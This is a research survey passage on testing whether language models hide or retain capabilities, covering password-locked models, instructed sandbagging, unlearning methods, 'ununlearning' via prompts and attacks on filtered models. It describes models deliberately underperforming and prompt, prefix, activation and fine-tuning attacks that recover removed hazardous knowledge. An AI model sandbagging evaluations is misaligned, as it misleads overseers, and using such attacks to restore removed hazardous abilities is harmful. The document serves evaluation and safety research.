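To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model that does not show an ability they know it has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. By their definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words like a professional, but it cannot include a French–English dictionary.

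To lock a model, they trained it on two sets of question-and-answer pairs together:

{(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}.

For coding problems, the strong answers came from a model with 7 billion parameters and the weak ones from a model with 1 billion. The password was an ordinary sentence. Most of the prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that only the right one would unlock the model. The finished model codes like the larger model when the prompt contains the right password and like the smaller one otherwise.

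The researchers then tried to restore the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, this took a few hundred demonstrations. Few-shot prompts were sometimes not enough on MMLU, partly because each MMLU prompt in the locking data already contained one correctly solved question, so the model had learned to answer badly despite a good example. The researchers acknowledge that these models are not a good test of prompt attacks in general, because nobody made a special effort to harden them against jailbreaks.

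Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (November 2026) found the opposite ranking in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They used two types of Mistral model from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). The password-locked type had learned to give wrong answers without the password. The circuit-broken type had been trained further so that its internal representations, as well as its answers, differed when the password was missing.

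The table gives accuracy without the password. "Prefilled reply" means that the researchers began the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to stating the correct answer. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
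| Five solved examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Prefilled reply | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, probably because of the amount of training data. Fine-tuning runs elsewhere in the paper used only four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for MMLU. Testers may therefore get more from putting solved questions in the prompt when they have only a handful, and from fine-tuning when they have hundreds.

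The circuit-broken models scored little more than 25% with few-shot examples, which is what guessing gives on four-option questions. But the base model still had the ability, because a prefilled reply raised its score to 60.8%. A tester who tried only few-shot prompts would have missed this ability. The comparison leaves out each model's score with the password, so it is unclear what share of the ability any method recovered.

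### Models told to underperform

Niyigaba and colleagues also hid abilities without training, by instructing models to give wrong answers. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. These are the results on MMLU, with the fine-tuned models trained on four demonstrations.

| Model | Instruction alone | With five examples | After LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 64.9% |
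| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 74.5% |

Five examples with correct answers were enough to override the instruction to answer incorrectly in Qwen, which then beat its fine-tuned version. Mistral did worse with the examples. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 16.5% to 6.4%. Guessing would give about 25%, so a score this low means the model must have known many of the answers in order to avoid them. Perhaps the examples made the task clearer and so helped it follow the instruction.

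The examples came from MMLU even when the test was ARC-Challenge or WMDP, but Qwen's WMDP score rose from 30.3% to 63.8%. Five general exam questions can hardly have taught the model hazardous biology, chemistry or hacking, so they must have worked by showing it the format or by signalling that it should make a serious attempt.

Few-shot prompts do not reliably restore a suppressed ability, even when the ability is fully intact. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also found prompting unreliable against password-locked models, but training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in all of them. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score alone does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

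### Examples given to unlearned models

Unlearned models are a closer match for ablated ones, because their developers meant to remove the knowledge. In an early study, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) report that methods such as five-shot prompts and questions rewritten as poems raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1750%. A rise of 1750% multiplies a score by 18.5, and accuracy can't exceed 100%, so that model must have started at about 5.4% or lower. Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so at least part of such a rise comes from getting the model to give a valid answer at all.

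*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested a model unlearned with RMU on plain WMDP biology questions. The model replied with one of the four answer letters only 37% of the time. Its accuracy was 14.3% when all other replies counted as wrong, and 30.2% when the letter it gave the highest probability counted as its answer. An example that only fixed the answer format could therefore double the score.

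In their tests, five examples from other questions did not recover the knowledge from RMU models or from models treated with ELM, another unlearning method. But putting a passage of meaningless Hindi text before the question raised an ELM model's score to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model, so the ELM model still had the knowledge.

The 2026 experiment by Sondej and colleagues has better controls. Each example was a multiple-choice question with its answer, and no test question appeared among the examples. The researchers had also tuned every unlearning method to resist the five-example version of this attack. The table shows the biology scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The UNDIAL method trains a model on adjusted versions of its own output probabilities.

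| Unlearning method | No examples | Five examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.495 | 0.517 | 0.549 |
| NPO | 0.139 | 0.511 | 0.544 |
| UNDIAL | 0.132 | 0.510 | 0.539 |
| GradDiff | 0.320 | 0.394 | 0.415 |
| RMU | 0.205 | 0.294 | 0.318 |
| SimNPO | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.157 |
| RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

For NPO and UNDIAL, five examples closed about 98% of the gap to the original model given the same prompt. Because the examples did not contain the answers, this is strong evidence that both methods left the knowledge in the weights. The paper describes the score in one place as accuracy with randomly sampled answers and in another as an average probability of the correct answer's tokens, so comparing scores within the paper is safer than comparing them with results from elsewhere.

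The results for Qwen3.5-9B are much less clear. The original model scored 0.102 without examples, 0.163 with five and 0.222 with ten, though nobody had removed anything from it. Three of the unlearned versions (GradDiff, SimNPO and RMU) scored higher than the original before the attack, and five examples lowered their scores. The examples seem to have mostly changed how this model answered.

RepSelect, the method Sondej and colleagues propose, stayed near zero on both models. They found that the strongest directions in an ordinary unlearning update mostly encode content shared by the forget and retain text. RepSelect therefore multiplies the update along each of the top directions by λ_min/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the strength of that direction and λ_min is the smallest strength among them. It does this once on the input side of each weight matrix and once on the output side, so the total factor is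 (λ_min/λᵢ)². The update then falls mainly on weaker directions that are specific to the forget set. Fine-tuning also recovered little, raising the probability of correct biology answers only from 0.017 to 0.033, compared with 0.160 for the original model before any attack. But if the few-shot scores are accuracies on four-option questions, 0.001 is far below what random guessing would give. The method may have made the model unable to give a valid answer on this subject rather than removing the knowledge.

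Examples can also bring back behaviour that training has suppressed. *In-Context Learning Can Re-learn Forbidden Tasks*, a 2024 paper by Xhonneux and colleagues, describes this effect for tasks that a model has learned to refuse. Sondej and colleagues ran a related test with harmful replies to questions about hurting animals, a subject they chose because it takes no specialist knowledge. RMU had lowered the Llama model's probability of such replies to 0.004. Five harmful exchanges in the prompt raised it to 0.178, close to the original model's 0.200. The examples supplied no new facts and only signalled the model to write replies it could already produce.

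### Controls that separate the effects

A tester can find out which effect is at work by changing the examples and keeping everything else the same.

| Examples in the prompt | What they can provide |
|---|---|
| Solved questions from an unrelated subject | The format and a signal to attempt the task |
| Questions from the target subject with shuffled answers | The format, the signal and a pointer to the subject |
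| Correctly solved questions from the target subject, with none of the tested facts | All of these, and possibly a general method for solving such questions |
| Questions whose labels are consistent but meaningless symbols | A new mapping that the model has to learn |

If unrelated examples bring the whole gain, as the MMLU examples may have done for Qwen on WMDP, the model only needed the format or the signal. If the examples have to come from the target subject but still work with wrong answers, the subject itself probably helps the model find its knowledge. Every version of the test needs held-out questions, and the tester has to check that they share neither wording nor facts with the examples, because two differently worded questions can test the same fact. This is one reason Sondej and colleagues started from a version of WMDP without duplicate questions.

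Shuffled answers are harder to interpret in a locked model. Ordinary models tolerate wrong answers in their examples, but a locked model has learned to imitate a weak one, and a run of wrong answers may prompt it to continue the imitation. A drop in score would then mean that correct answers had served as a signal, even if the model learned nothing from their content. Fine-tuning poses a similar problem because some recovery can come from merely disturbing the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a locked model on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised accuracy on two of four tasks.

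Prompts that give guidance can do more than help a model retrieve suppressed knowledge. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers made three models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. Without hints, the models recovered only 11 of the 20 between them. With more explicit hints, the unlearned versions of one small Qwen model succeeded more often on average than the original had. The original presumably knew at least as much about the algorithms, so the hints must account for much of the unlearned versions' success.

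### Why a locked model cannot stand in for an ablated one

The password proves that a locked model has the ability, so if five examples fail to bring it out, the tester knows that the method missed something. An ablated model offers no such proof. Let p be the tester's initial probability that the ability survived ablation, s the chance that the method recovers an ability that is present, and f the chance that it seems to recover one that is absent. After a failed attempt, the probability that the ability is still there is

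p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With p = 0.5 and f = 0, a failed attempt lowers this probability to 0.09 if s is 0.9, but only to 0.47 if s is 0.1.

Locked models give an estimate of s for an intact ability behind a simple condition. What remains of an ability after ablation is more likely to be partial and scattered, so s could be much lower. Even among locked models, s varies. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by later fine-tuning. They also warn that hidden abilities in real models may be less salient than those in their experiments, where training had specifically strengthened the ability.

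A successful attack on a locked model is no evidence about an ablated one, because the locked model still has the capability. A tester needs models trained on filtered data to estimate f, such as those that the Deep Ignorance project attacked with 16 examples in the prompt.

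## Putting the removed knowledge back through the prompt

In a few-shot attack, the solved questions leave out the tested facts, so any facts the model recovers must come from its weights. A user can also write the missing facts into the prompt, and changing the weights does not prevent this. Shumailov and colleagues call this effect "ununlearning" and base their case against unlearning as a safety measure on it.

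### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

Their argument divides knowledge into axioms and theorems. Axioms are the smallest units, which the model takes as given, and theorems are concepts that it derives from them. Their cat, tiger and zebra example has six axioms, all of them features, and three theorems:

- Cat = ears + eyes + tail
- Tiger = cat + big + striped
- Zebra = big + striped + gallops

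Even if a developer removes the concept of "tiger" perfectly, the model still knows the terms that define it, such as "big" and "striped", so a user can restore the concept in one sentence. An invented name would work just as well as "tiger". To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" or "striped" too, and the model could then no longer reason properly about zebras.

Removing more knowledge makes the attack only gradually harder. If "cat" were gone as well, the user would need two definitions instead of one. The attack fails only if the user cannot explain a necessary missing term using concepts the model still has. Few real concepts have definitions as short as the one for "tiger", so the example probably makes the attack look easier than it usually is.

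In a second example, closer to the danger that worries developers, the developer removes every use of the word for a type of weapon. The user then gives little more than a description of the weapon under another name, and the model works out the rest from chemistry it needs for school essays. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about computer security, where a model might rebuild an exploit from basic programming concepts.

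### Why perfect removal does not help

Shumailov and colleagues write M for the original model, X̂ for the impermissible material and M̂ for the model after unlearning. Ununlearning succeeds if the attacker finds a prompt for which

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂).

With the prompt, the unlearned model responds to the forbidden material much as the original did without it.

The argument extends to models that never trained on the material because of how researchers define perfect unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definition as

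L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R),

where Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone, and L is the distribution over the weights that each procedure can produce. Perfect unlearning therefore does exactly as well as never having trained on the data. If a one-line definition lets the retrained model reason about tigers, it will do the same for the perfectly unlearned model. Data filtering offers no more protection, since a perfectly filtered model is such a retrained model. In that case M is a hypothetical twin that did see the forbidden data.

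However, the condition does not limit what the prompt can contain, so a prompt that includes the whole answer satisfies it. It also does not specify how closely the two sides must match, or on how many questions. For example, one sentence describing tigers as big, striped cats lets a model infer that a tiger has a tail, but not where tigers live or what they hunt, which the original model had learned from many other texts.

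### Copying, combining and relearning

*UnUnlearning* reports no experiment. It acknowledges that models cannot solve every task from a description alone, so how much its argument matters in practice depends on how well models can use the information in the prompt.

Copying an answer from a passage takes the least ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on data without hazardous biology answered questions on the subject well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, though anyone who can find such a passage can also read it without a model.

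Combining several supplied facts is harder. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 contexts with information largely absent from training data, such as the laws of an invented country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. In a check without the contexts, fewer than 1% of the tasks were solvable. With the contexts, ten leading models, all since replaced by newer ones, solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

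Even for those models, the scores understate how much they learned from the prompt. A solution had to pass every item on its task's checklist, and the checklists averaged 16.6 items. If the items were independent, a model that passed each one 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

The type of task also made a large difference. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying an explicit legal or regulatory provision, but the average was 11.8% on tasks that required inferring laws from data or reasoning inside a simulated environment. The tiger attack belongs to the easier type because the user states the rule outright. Success rates also fell as the input grew longer, which favours an attacker who needs to supply only a short definition.

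Dou and colleagues point out that the knowledge in their tasks is new but the reasoning comes from the model. The same is true of ununlearning. The small story model from the running example, with 26 million weights, could probably do little with a definition, but a much more capable model with the same gap in its knowledge might need only a sentence.

A definition may not be enough to restore abilities that take long practice. Translation is a useful test because researchers can give a model a grammar book for a language it has never seen, such as Kalamang, a Papuan language. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) found that putting a grammar book in the prompt improved translation between English and Kalamang, but almost all of the improvement came from the book's translated example sentences. They found no evidence that the models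 could make effective use of its grammatical explanations.

The overview *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes English translations from several such languages as "almost usable" when the prompt contains dictionary entries and a full grammar book. For this skill, then, examples helped more than explanation, which did little. But examples are much like training data, and only a limited number fit in a prompt.

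*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) uses further training to make models better at translating with the help of dictionary entries, example sentences and a passage of grammar in the prompt. This kind of training teaches a model to use reference material in general, so a later model could regain a removed skill from a prompt that fails today, even if its developer had removed the same data just as thoroughly.

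### What the user must already know

Ununlearning requires the user to have the missing information. The model adds little when that information is the whole answer, but it may add a great deal when the information is only a description or one fact among many.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which neither the user nor the model has the answer at the start. A developer completely removes one person's records by retraining the model without them. A user then enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something sensitive about the person's health from what it learned from similar people's records.

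They also consider a user who has found instructions for making a toxic molecule but cannot follow them. The model could help by explaining the difficult parts or by supplying one harmless detail that the user lacks. How dangerous the model is therefore depends partly on what the user knows, which no test of the model alone can measure. The objection that the attacker must already have the information is strongest when the model only copies that information, and much weaker when the model combines or explains it.

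### Unlearning that keeps supplied knowledge usable

Some developers want a model to use removed knowledge when a user supplies it. A company might have to remove a book chapter from a model for copyright reasons but still want the model to answer questions about the chapter when a customer pastes it in. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, call this ability "contextual utility" and treat its loss as a defect.

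Researchers applied six unlearning methods to models that had learned about TOFU's invented authors, using a forget set of 5% of the data. They asked each question about the forgotten authors once on its own and once with the correct answer in the prompt. A judge model marked each reply right or wrong, and its marks matched a human annotator's on 97.5% of a sample of 120 replies.

On Gemma-2B-IT, a model with about 2 billion parameters, unlearning lowered performance by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method, when the prompt supplied the answer. RMU, gradient ascent and GradDiff reduced it almost to zero. One question, also used in REBEL's published trace, was about the author who grew up in Karachi. When the prompt included a passage that named Karachi, the NPO model replied that she grew up in Tokyo, and the RMU model produced gibberish.

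RMU fails here because the supplied passage is forget text, which sets off the method's disruption of the activations. NPO fails because its penalty on the correct answer can carry over to prompts that state that answer. UNDIAL, which does not penalise the old answer, did less damage. It also removed less knowledge, since its models still answered 38% to 39% of the questions correctly without the passage.

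This contradicts part of the original argument. Shumailov and colleagues reasoned that if even exact unlearning is vulnerable to ununlearning, imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse. But some imperfect methods also damage the model's ability to understand text about the subject, so a supplied passage helps it less than it would help a model that never saw the data. This damage is not a dependable safeguard, because an adversarial prefix recovered a lot of knowledge from a model treated with RMU in tests by Łucki and colleagues.

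*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also reports a failed recovery. Five demonstrations from the forget set did not restore the forgotten knowledge in a version of Yi-6B unlearned with gradient ascent. The demonstrations presumably did not answer the test questions, and gradient ascent can damage a model generally, so this result is weak evidence of what happens when a user supplies the exact fact needed.

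To repair the damage, Peng and colleagues add a third term to the unlearning objective. Training minimises

J = −λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + λ_c C,

where L_f is the loss on the forget set, L_r is the loss on the retain set, and the λ values set the weight of each term. The new term C is the average, over forget questions q with their supplied passages c, of

KL(p_new(· | q, c) ‖ p_orig(· | q, c)).

Here p_new and p_orig are the output distributions of the model in training and of a frozen copy of the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

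KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The KL term is zero only when the model's output distribution matches the original model's. When the prompt includes a passage, this term pulls the model back towards the original model's output. The forget term still pushes the model away from the old answer when there is no passage.

The term therefore trains the new model to reproduce the original model's behaviour, including any mistakes the original makes about the passage. The original also still contains knowledge of the forgotten authors, so its replies may draw on that knowledge as well as on the passage. A model retrained without those authors would be a better standard, but developers use unlearning to avoid the cost of retraining.

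The table gives the share of replies the judge marked correct. Ideally, the score would be low without the passage and high with it.

| Model and method | No passage, standard | No passage, with KL term | Passage supplied, standard | Passage supplied, with KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
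| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The term restored the use of supplied facts almost completely, and with RMU it weakened forgetting very little. With NPO, both models answered more questions without the passage. Each increase was 0.06, exactly the loss of forgetting that the researchers had decided to tolerate when they chose λ_c. They measured forgetting with plain questions only, so the new models might reveal more of the removed knowledge than the old ones under adversarial prompts.

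These near-perfect scores mostly reflect copying, because the passage was itself the correct answer. In a harder test on Gemma, the researchers used longer generated paragraphs that could support the answer without stating it directly. With the KL term, RMU scored 0.605, NPO 0.850 and UNDIAL 0.865. When the prompt contained the right statement and five that contradicted it, RMU with the KL term scored 0.345, compared with 0.005 for standard RMU.

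### Whether using supplied knowledge counts as recovery

Barez and colleagues define the goal of unlearning for AI safety as a system that "cannot express or leverage the forgotten information". These models fail that standard, because a model that answers 99% of questions from a supplied passage is clearly leveraging that information.

Yoon and colleagues would judge the same models by comparing them with a model retrained without the forget set. A retrained model can presumably read a passage about an invented author, so the RMU model that produces gibberish fails by this standard. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a specified set of training data. In their view, removing a hazardous capability is a different problem, because a policy determines what the model may do.

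The two sides have different purposes in mind, so they disagree less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues limit their proposal to harmless but protected material, such as copyrighted text or a user's own records. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude privacy from their argument and consider only developers who want to prevent a certain use.

If knowledge is removed to stop a company from keeping someone's data in its model, the model should normally still be able to use a passage that the user has the right to supply. Privacy law can complicate this, since Bogen and colleagues note that California's regulators treat inferred information as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile. A deletion that satisfies the person who asked for it may therefore not cover what the model can infer about them from a later prompt.

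If the purpose is to stop the model from helping with a weapon, the same behaviour means the safeguard has failed, even if the developer removed all the material from the weights. The filters that Shumailov and colleagues recommend also have limits. Whether a request is dangerous can depend on its context, and an attacker can split a forbidden question into parts that look harmless. Even a refusal can help an attacker by revealing which recipes are worth pursuing.

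A developer may want one model to help a vetted laboratory that pastes in its own virology papers, but not a member of the public who does the same. If both users submit the same text, the model will process it the same way, so the developer needs access controls around the model. For example, the developer could give only trusted users a database of the removed material, as *Deep Ignorance* suggests, and filter what everyone else can submit.

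## Deep Ignorance: prompt attacks on models never taught the material

Testing models that never learned the material shows how much an attack raises a score when there is nothing to recover. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published the most complete comparison of attacks on such models. They trained language models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology, then attacked them with few-shot prompts, optimized prefixes, perturbed activations, fine-tuning and passages that contained the answer.

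### How the researchers kept the material out

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, for the annealing phase, included many more scientific papers and exercises. The researchers trained only until the unfiltered model got about half of the WMDP biology questions right, so all of these models are weak by current standards.

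To find the text to remove, Deep Ignorance used a Llama model to extract technical terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Any document with at least two of these terms was suspect. The "Strong Filter" removed every suspect document, which came to 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "Weak Filter" treated the web pages the same way, but it passed suspect annealing documents to a classifier and removed only those flagged, which came to 4.96% of the annealing documents. The training of the two filtered models therefore differs only in the annealing phase, which is the last eleventh.

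On a varied set of labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. One document removed from the annealing data was a news report on oil prices during a wave of Covid. The researchers did not measure how much hazardous text remained in the real training data, so "never taught" is only approximately true of these models. Any hazardous document the filter misses trains the whole network, which is one reason to compare filtering with isolation when labels are incomplete.

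Losing so much harmless text did little harm to the filtered models' general performance. Across four benchmarks, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the Strong Filter model 55.5% and the Weak Filter model 57.9%.

For comparison, the researchers applied Circuit Breaking to the unfiltered model. This is a post-hoc method that disrupts the model's internal processing of the target material, much as RMU does. It trains LoRA adapters at six layers with two aims:

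h_new(x) ≈ h_old(x) for retain text,

h_new(x) · h_old(x) ≈ 0 for forget text,

where h is the activation at one of those layers. A product of zero means that the new activation is at right angles to the old one, so later layers can't read the information in its usual place. The original weights stay as they were beneath the adapters. A variant adds latent adversarial training (LAT), which, like AdvNPO, trains the model against perturbed activations.

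### How much of the score is test-taking skill

On WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark, always choosing the longest option scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Deep Ignorance also reports that three larger models, given the options without the questions, still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. An attack could therefore raise a model's score by making it better at spotting clues in the options, and a tester might mistake this for recovered knowledge.

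All three models got 405 of the questions right from the options alone. On those, the unfiltered model scored 73.3%, the Weak Filter model 56.8% and the Strong Filter model 49.1%. The researchers dropped these 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" multiple-choice subset.

They also built a cloze subset of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The tester puts each possible answer after the question in turn and computes

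score(a) = (1/n) Σ log p(aₜ | question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁),

where a₁ to aₙ are the answer's tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n keeps long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers.

The model card on EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page gives the scores on both subsets before any attack. The "Extra Weak Filter" used the classifier in both phases with a much higher threshold and removed only 0.94% of the web pages and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

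| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Extra Weak Filter | 38.0% | 29.4% |
| Weak Filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Strong Filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Unfiltered, Circuit Breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% |
| Unfiltered, Circuit Breaking and LAT | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak Filter, Circuit Breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| Strong Filter, Circuit Breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% |

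On the cloze subset, the Weak and Strong Filter models' scores are indistinguishable from guessing. A model that guessed on all 1,076 questions would usually score within about 2.6 percentage points of 25%. On the multiple-choice subset, the same models score 9 or 10 points above chance, which is too much to be luck.

Some of that excess may be knowledge that the filters missed, or sound reasoning from permitted biology. But clues in the options probably explain much of it, because the robust subset still contains some. The researchers removed only questions that all three larger models had answered correctly without the question text. Their published figures imply that one of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, also answered 291 of the remaining 868 (33.5%) correctly without the text. That is almost as high as the Weak Filter model's score with the text. Llama 3.3 is ten times larger than the Weak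 Filter model and probably better at using clues, so the comparison is only suggestive.

When the researchers added Circuit Breaking to the Weak Filter model, its multiple-choice score fell from 34.0% to 25.5%, but its cloze score stayed at 26.8%. This suggests that the model lost something that had helped it only when it could compare the options.

The researchers also ruled out unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format as the explanation for the gap between the models. Filtering might have removed too many biology quizzes, so they trained the unfiltered and Weak Filter models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist caught. Both models' scores rose by about 2 points and the gap stayed the same.

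In one failed experiment, the researchers had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with false biology and mixed the results into the annealing data, hoping to make the knowledge harder to restore. Instead, these documents often raised the scores of filtered models. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions, which would raise scores without adding knowledge. But the milder rewrites kept basic facts intact, so the models may also have learned a little real biology.

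### Few-shot prompts and optimized prefixes

The few-shot attack put 16 solved questions, none of them from the test, before each test question. The other prompt attack was a universal version of GCG. As in the tests by Che and colleagues, it optimized a single prefix to draw correct answers to many questions, in this case 32. The search ran for 20 steps with 256 candidates at each step. The researchers ran each attack three times.

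*Deep Ignorance* plots the results as bar charts without printing the scores. Both filtered models resisted few-shot prompts better than the unfiltered model, but worse than the models with Circuit Breaking. Filtering resisted GCG better on average than Circuit Breaking did. The filtered models held up best on the cloze questions.

Models with Circuit Breaking had slightly lower average scores than filtered models before the GCG attack and higher scores after it, so the prefix must have helped them more. This fits what the two methods do to the weights. Circuit Breaking, like RMU, disrupts the model's use of the knowledge but leaves it in place, so a prefix that weakens the disruption makes the knowledge usable again. A filtered model has little such knowledge to recover. Deep Ignorance does not test this explanation directly, but it agrees with the results of Łucki and colleagues on RMU.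 Unlike their attack, the 20-step search was not adapted to the method it was used against, so a determined attacker could probably recover more from the models with Circuit Breaking.

The few-shot result partly repeats the ranking without any attack. Circuit Breaking already had lower multiple-choice scores than the filtered models on plain questions, so its lower scores under few-shot prompts do not prove that the examples taught the filtered models anything. The examples may also have affected the two kinds of model in opposite ways. A filtered model can read the 16 biology questions normally and pick up the format, or a sense of which options tend to be right. For a model with Circuit Breaking, the same questions are forget text, so they may set off the disruption before the model reaches the test question.

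Results from combining the methods support this account. When the researchers added Circuit Breaking to filtered models, the few-shot attack stopped working. These models had little hazardous knowledge to suppress, so Circuit Breaking must have impaired their use of the examples or the options. A low few-shot score can therefore mean that the model processes text on the subject poorly, even if its weights contain plenty of knowledge about it.

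### Perturbed activations

The researchers also perturbed the model's activations at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 30. They optimized each perturbation over 64 steps to make the model answer 32 held-out questions correctly, then applied it to the test questions.

The attack worked surprisingly well on filtered models with multiple-choice questions but failed with cloze questions. If the attack had restored facts about viruses, those facts should have helped in both formats. Deep Ignorance suggests that the model instead learned a general heuristic for picking an option.

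For anyone who tests an ablated model, this is the most useful result in the study, because it shows an apparent recovery where there was almost nothing to recover. With p, s and f as for the locked models (the initial probability that the ability survived, and the chances of a true and a false recovery), the probability after an apparent success is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.9, a success raises this probability to 0.95 if f is 0.05, but only to 0.64 if f is 0.5. Results from the filtered models suggest that f for this attack is much higher with multiple-choice questions than with cloze questions. Without a filtered reference model, a tester who used only multiple-choice questions could easily have concluded that the removal had failed.

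The cloze format is a cleaner measure but a less sensitive one. Even the unfiltered model scored only 36.3%, about 11 points above chance. An attack that restored a tenth of the knowledge would therefore add about one point, which is less than the margin of error for 1,076 questions. An unchanged cloze score is good evidence against a large recovery, but a small one could go undetected.

### Fine-tuning

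The researchers also ran fine-tuning attacks with two kinds of text. In the hostile version, they trained each model on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, which include the sources of the test questions. They made two passes through the papers, training for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. In the benign version, they trained the models in the same way on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

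Benign fine-tuning is the better test of whether knowledge was hidden, because ordinary encyclopedia articles teach a model little about hazardous biology. If the model's score still jumps after training on them, it probably had the knowledge already. Scores jumped quickly for the models with Circuit Breaking but did not change for the filtered models.

Hostile fine-tuning improved every model's performance on the subject. Models with Circuit Breaking soon returned to the level of the unfiltered model, while the filtered models were still below it at the end. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-hoc methods. They call the filtered models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust because they expect that enough good data would eventually teach any model the subject.

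The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, compared with some 15,600 to train the model. The researchers think that good data would be harder to get than computing power, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. Fine-tuning on less carefully chosen data, 80,000 of the documents their own filter had removed, improved the models less than fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the WMDP papers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise concludes that a developer could train filtered material back into a model fairly efficiently, but that this would still be expensive for an adversary.

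Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't measure ignorance exactly, because a developer can make a subject harder for a model to learn than if the model had never been trained on it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interleaved ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent against medical knowledge. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model trained with filtering alone. An ablated model that resists fine-tuning better than the filtered reference model may therefore be harder to teach but contain no less knowledge.

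### A passage in the prompt

None of these attacks gave the model the facts it lacked. To test the effect of supplying those facts in the prompt, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one multiple-choice question about each. They told Claude to avoid making the correct option the longest, which removed at least one of WMDP's shortcuts. They then asked the model each question twice, once closed-book and once open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

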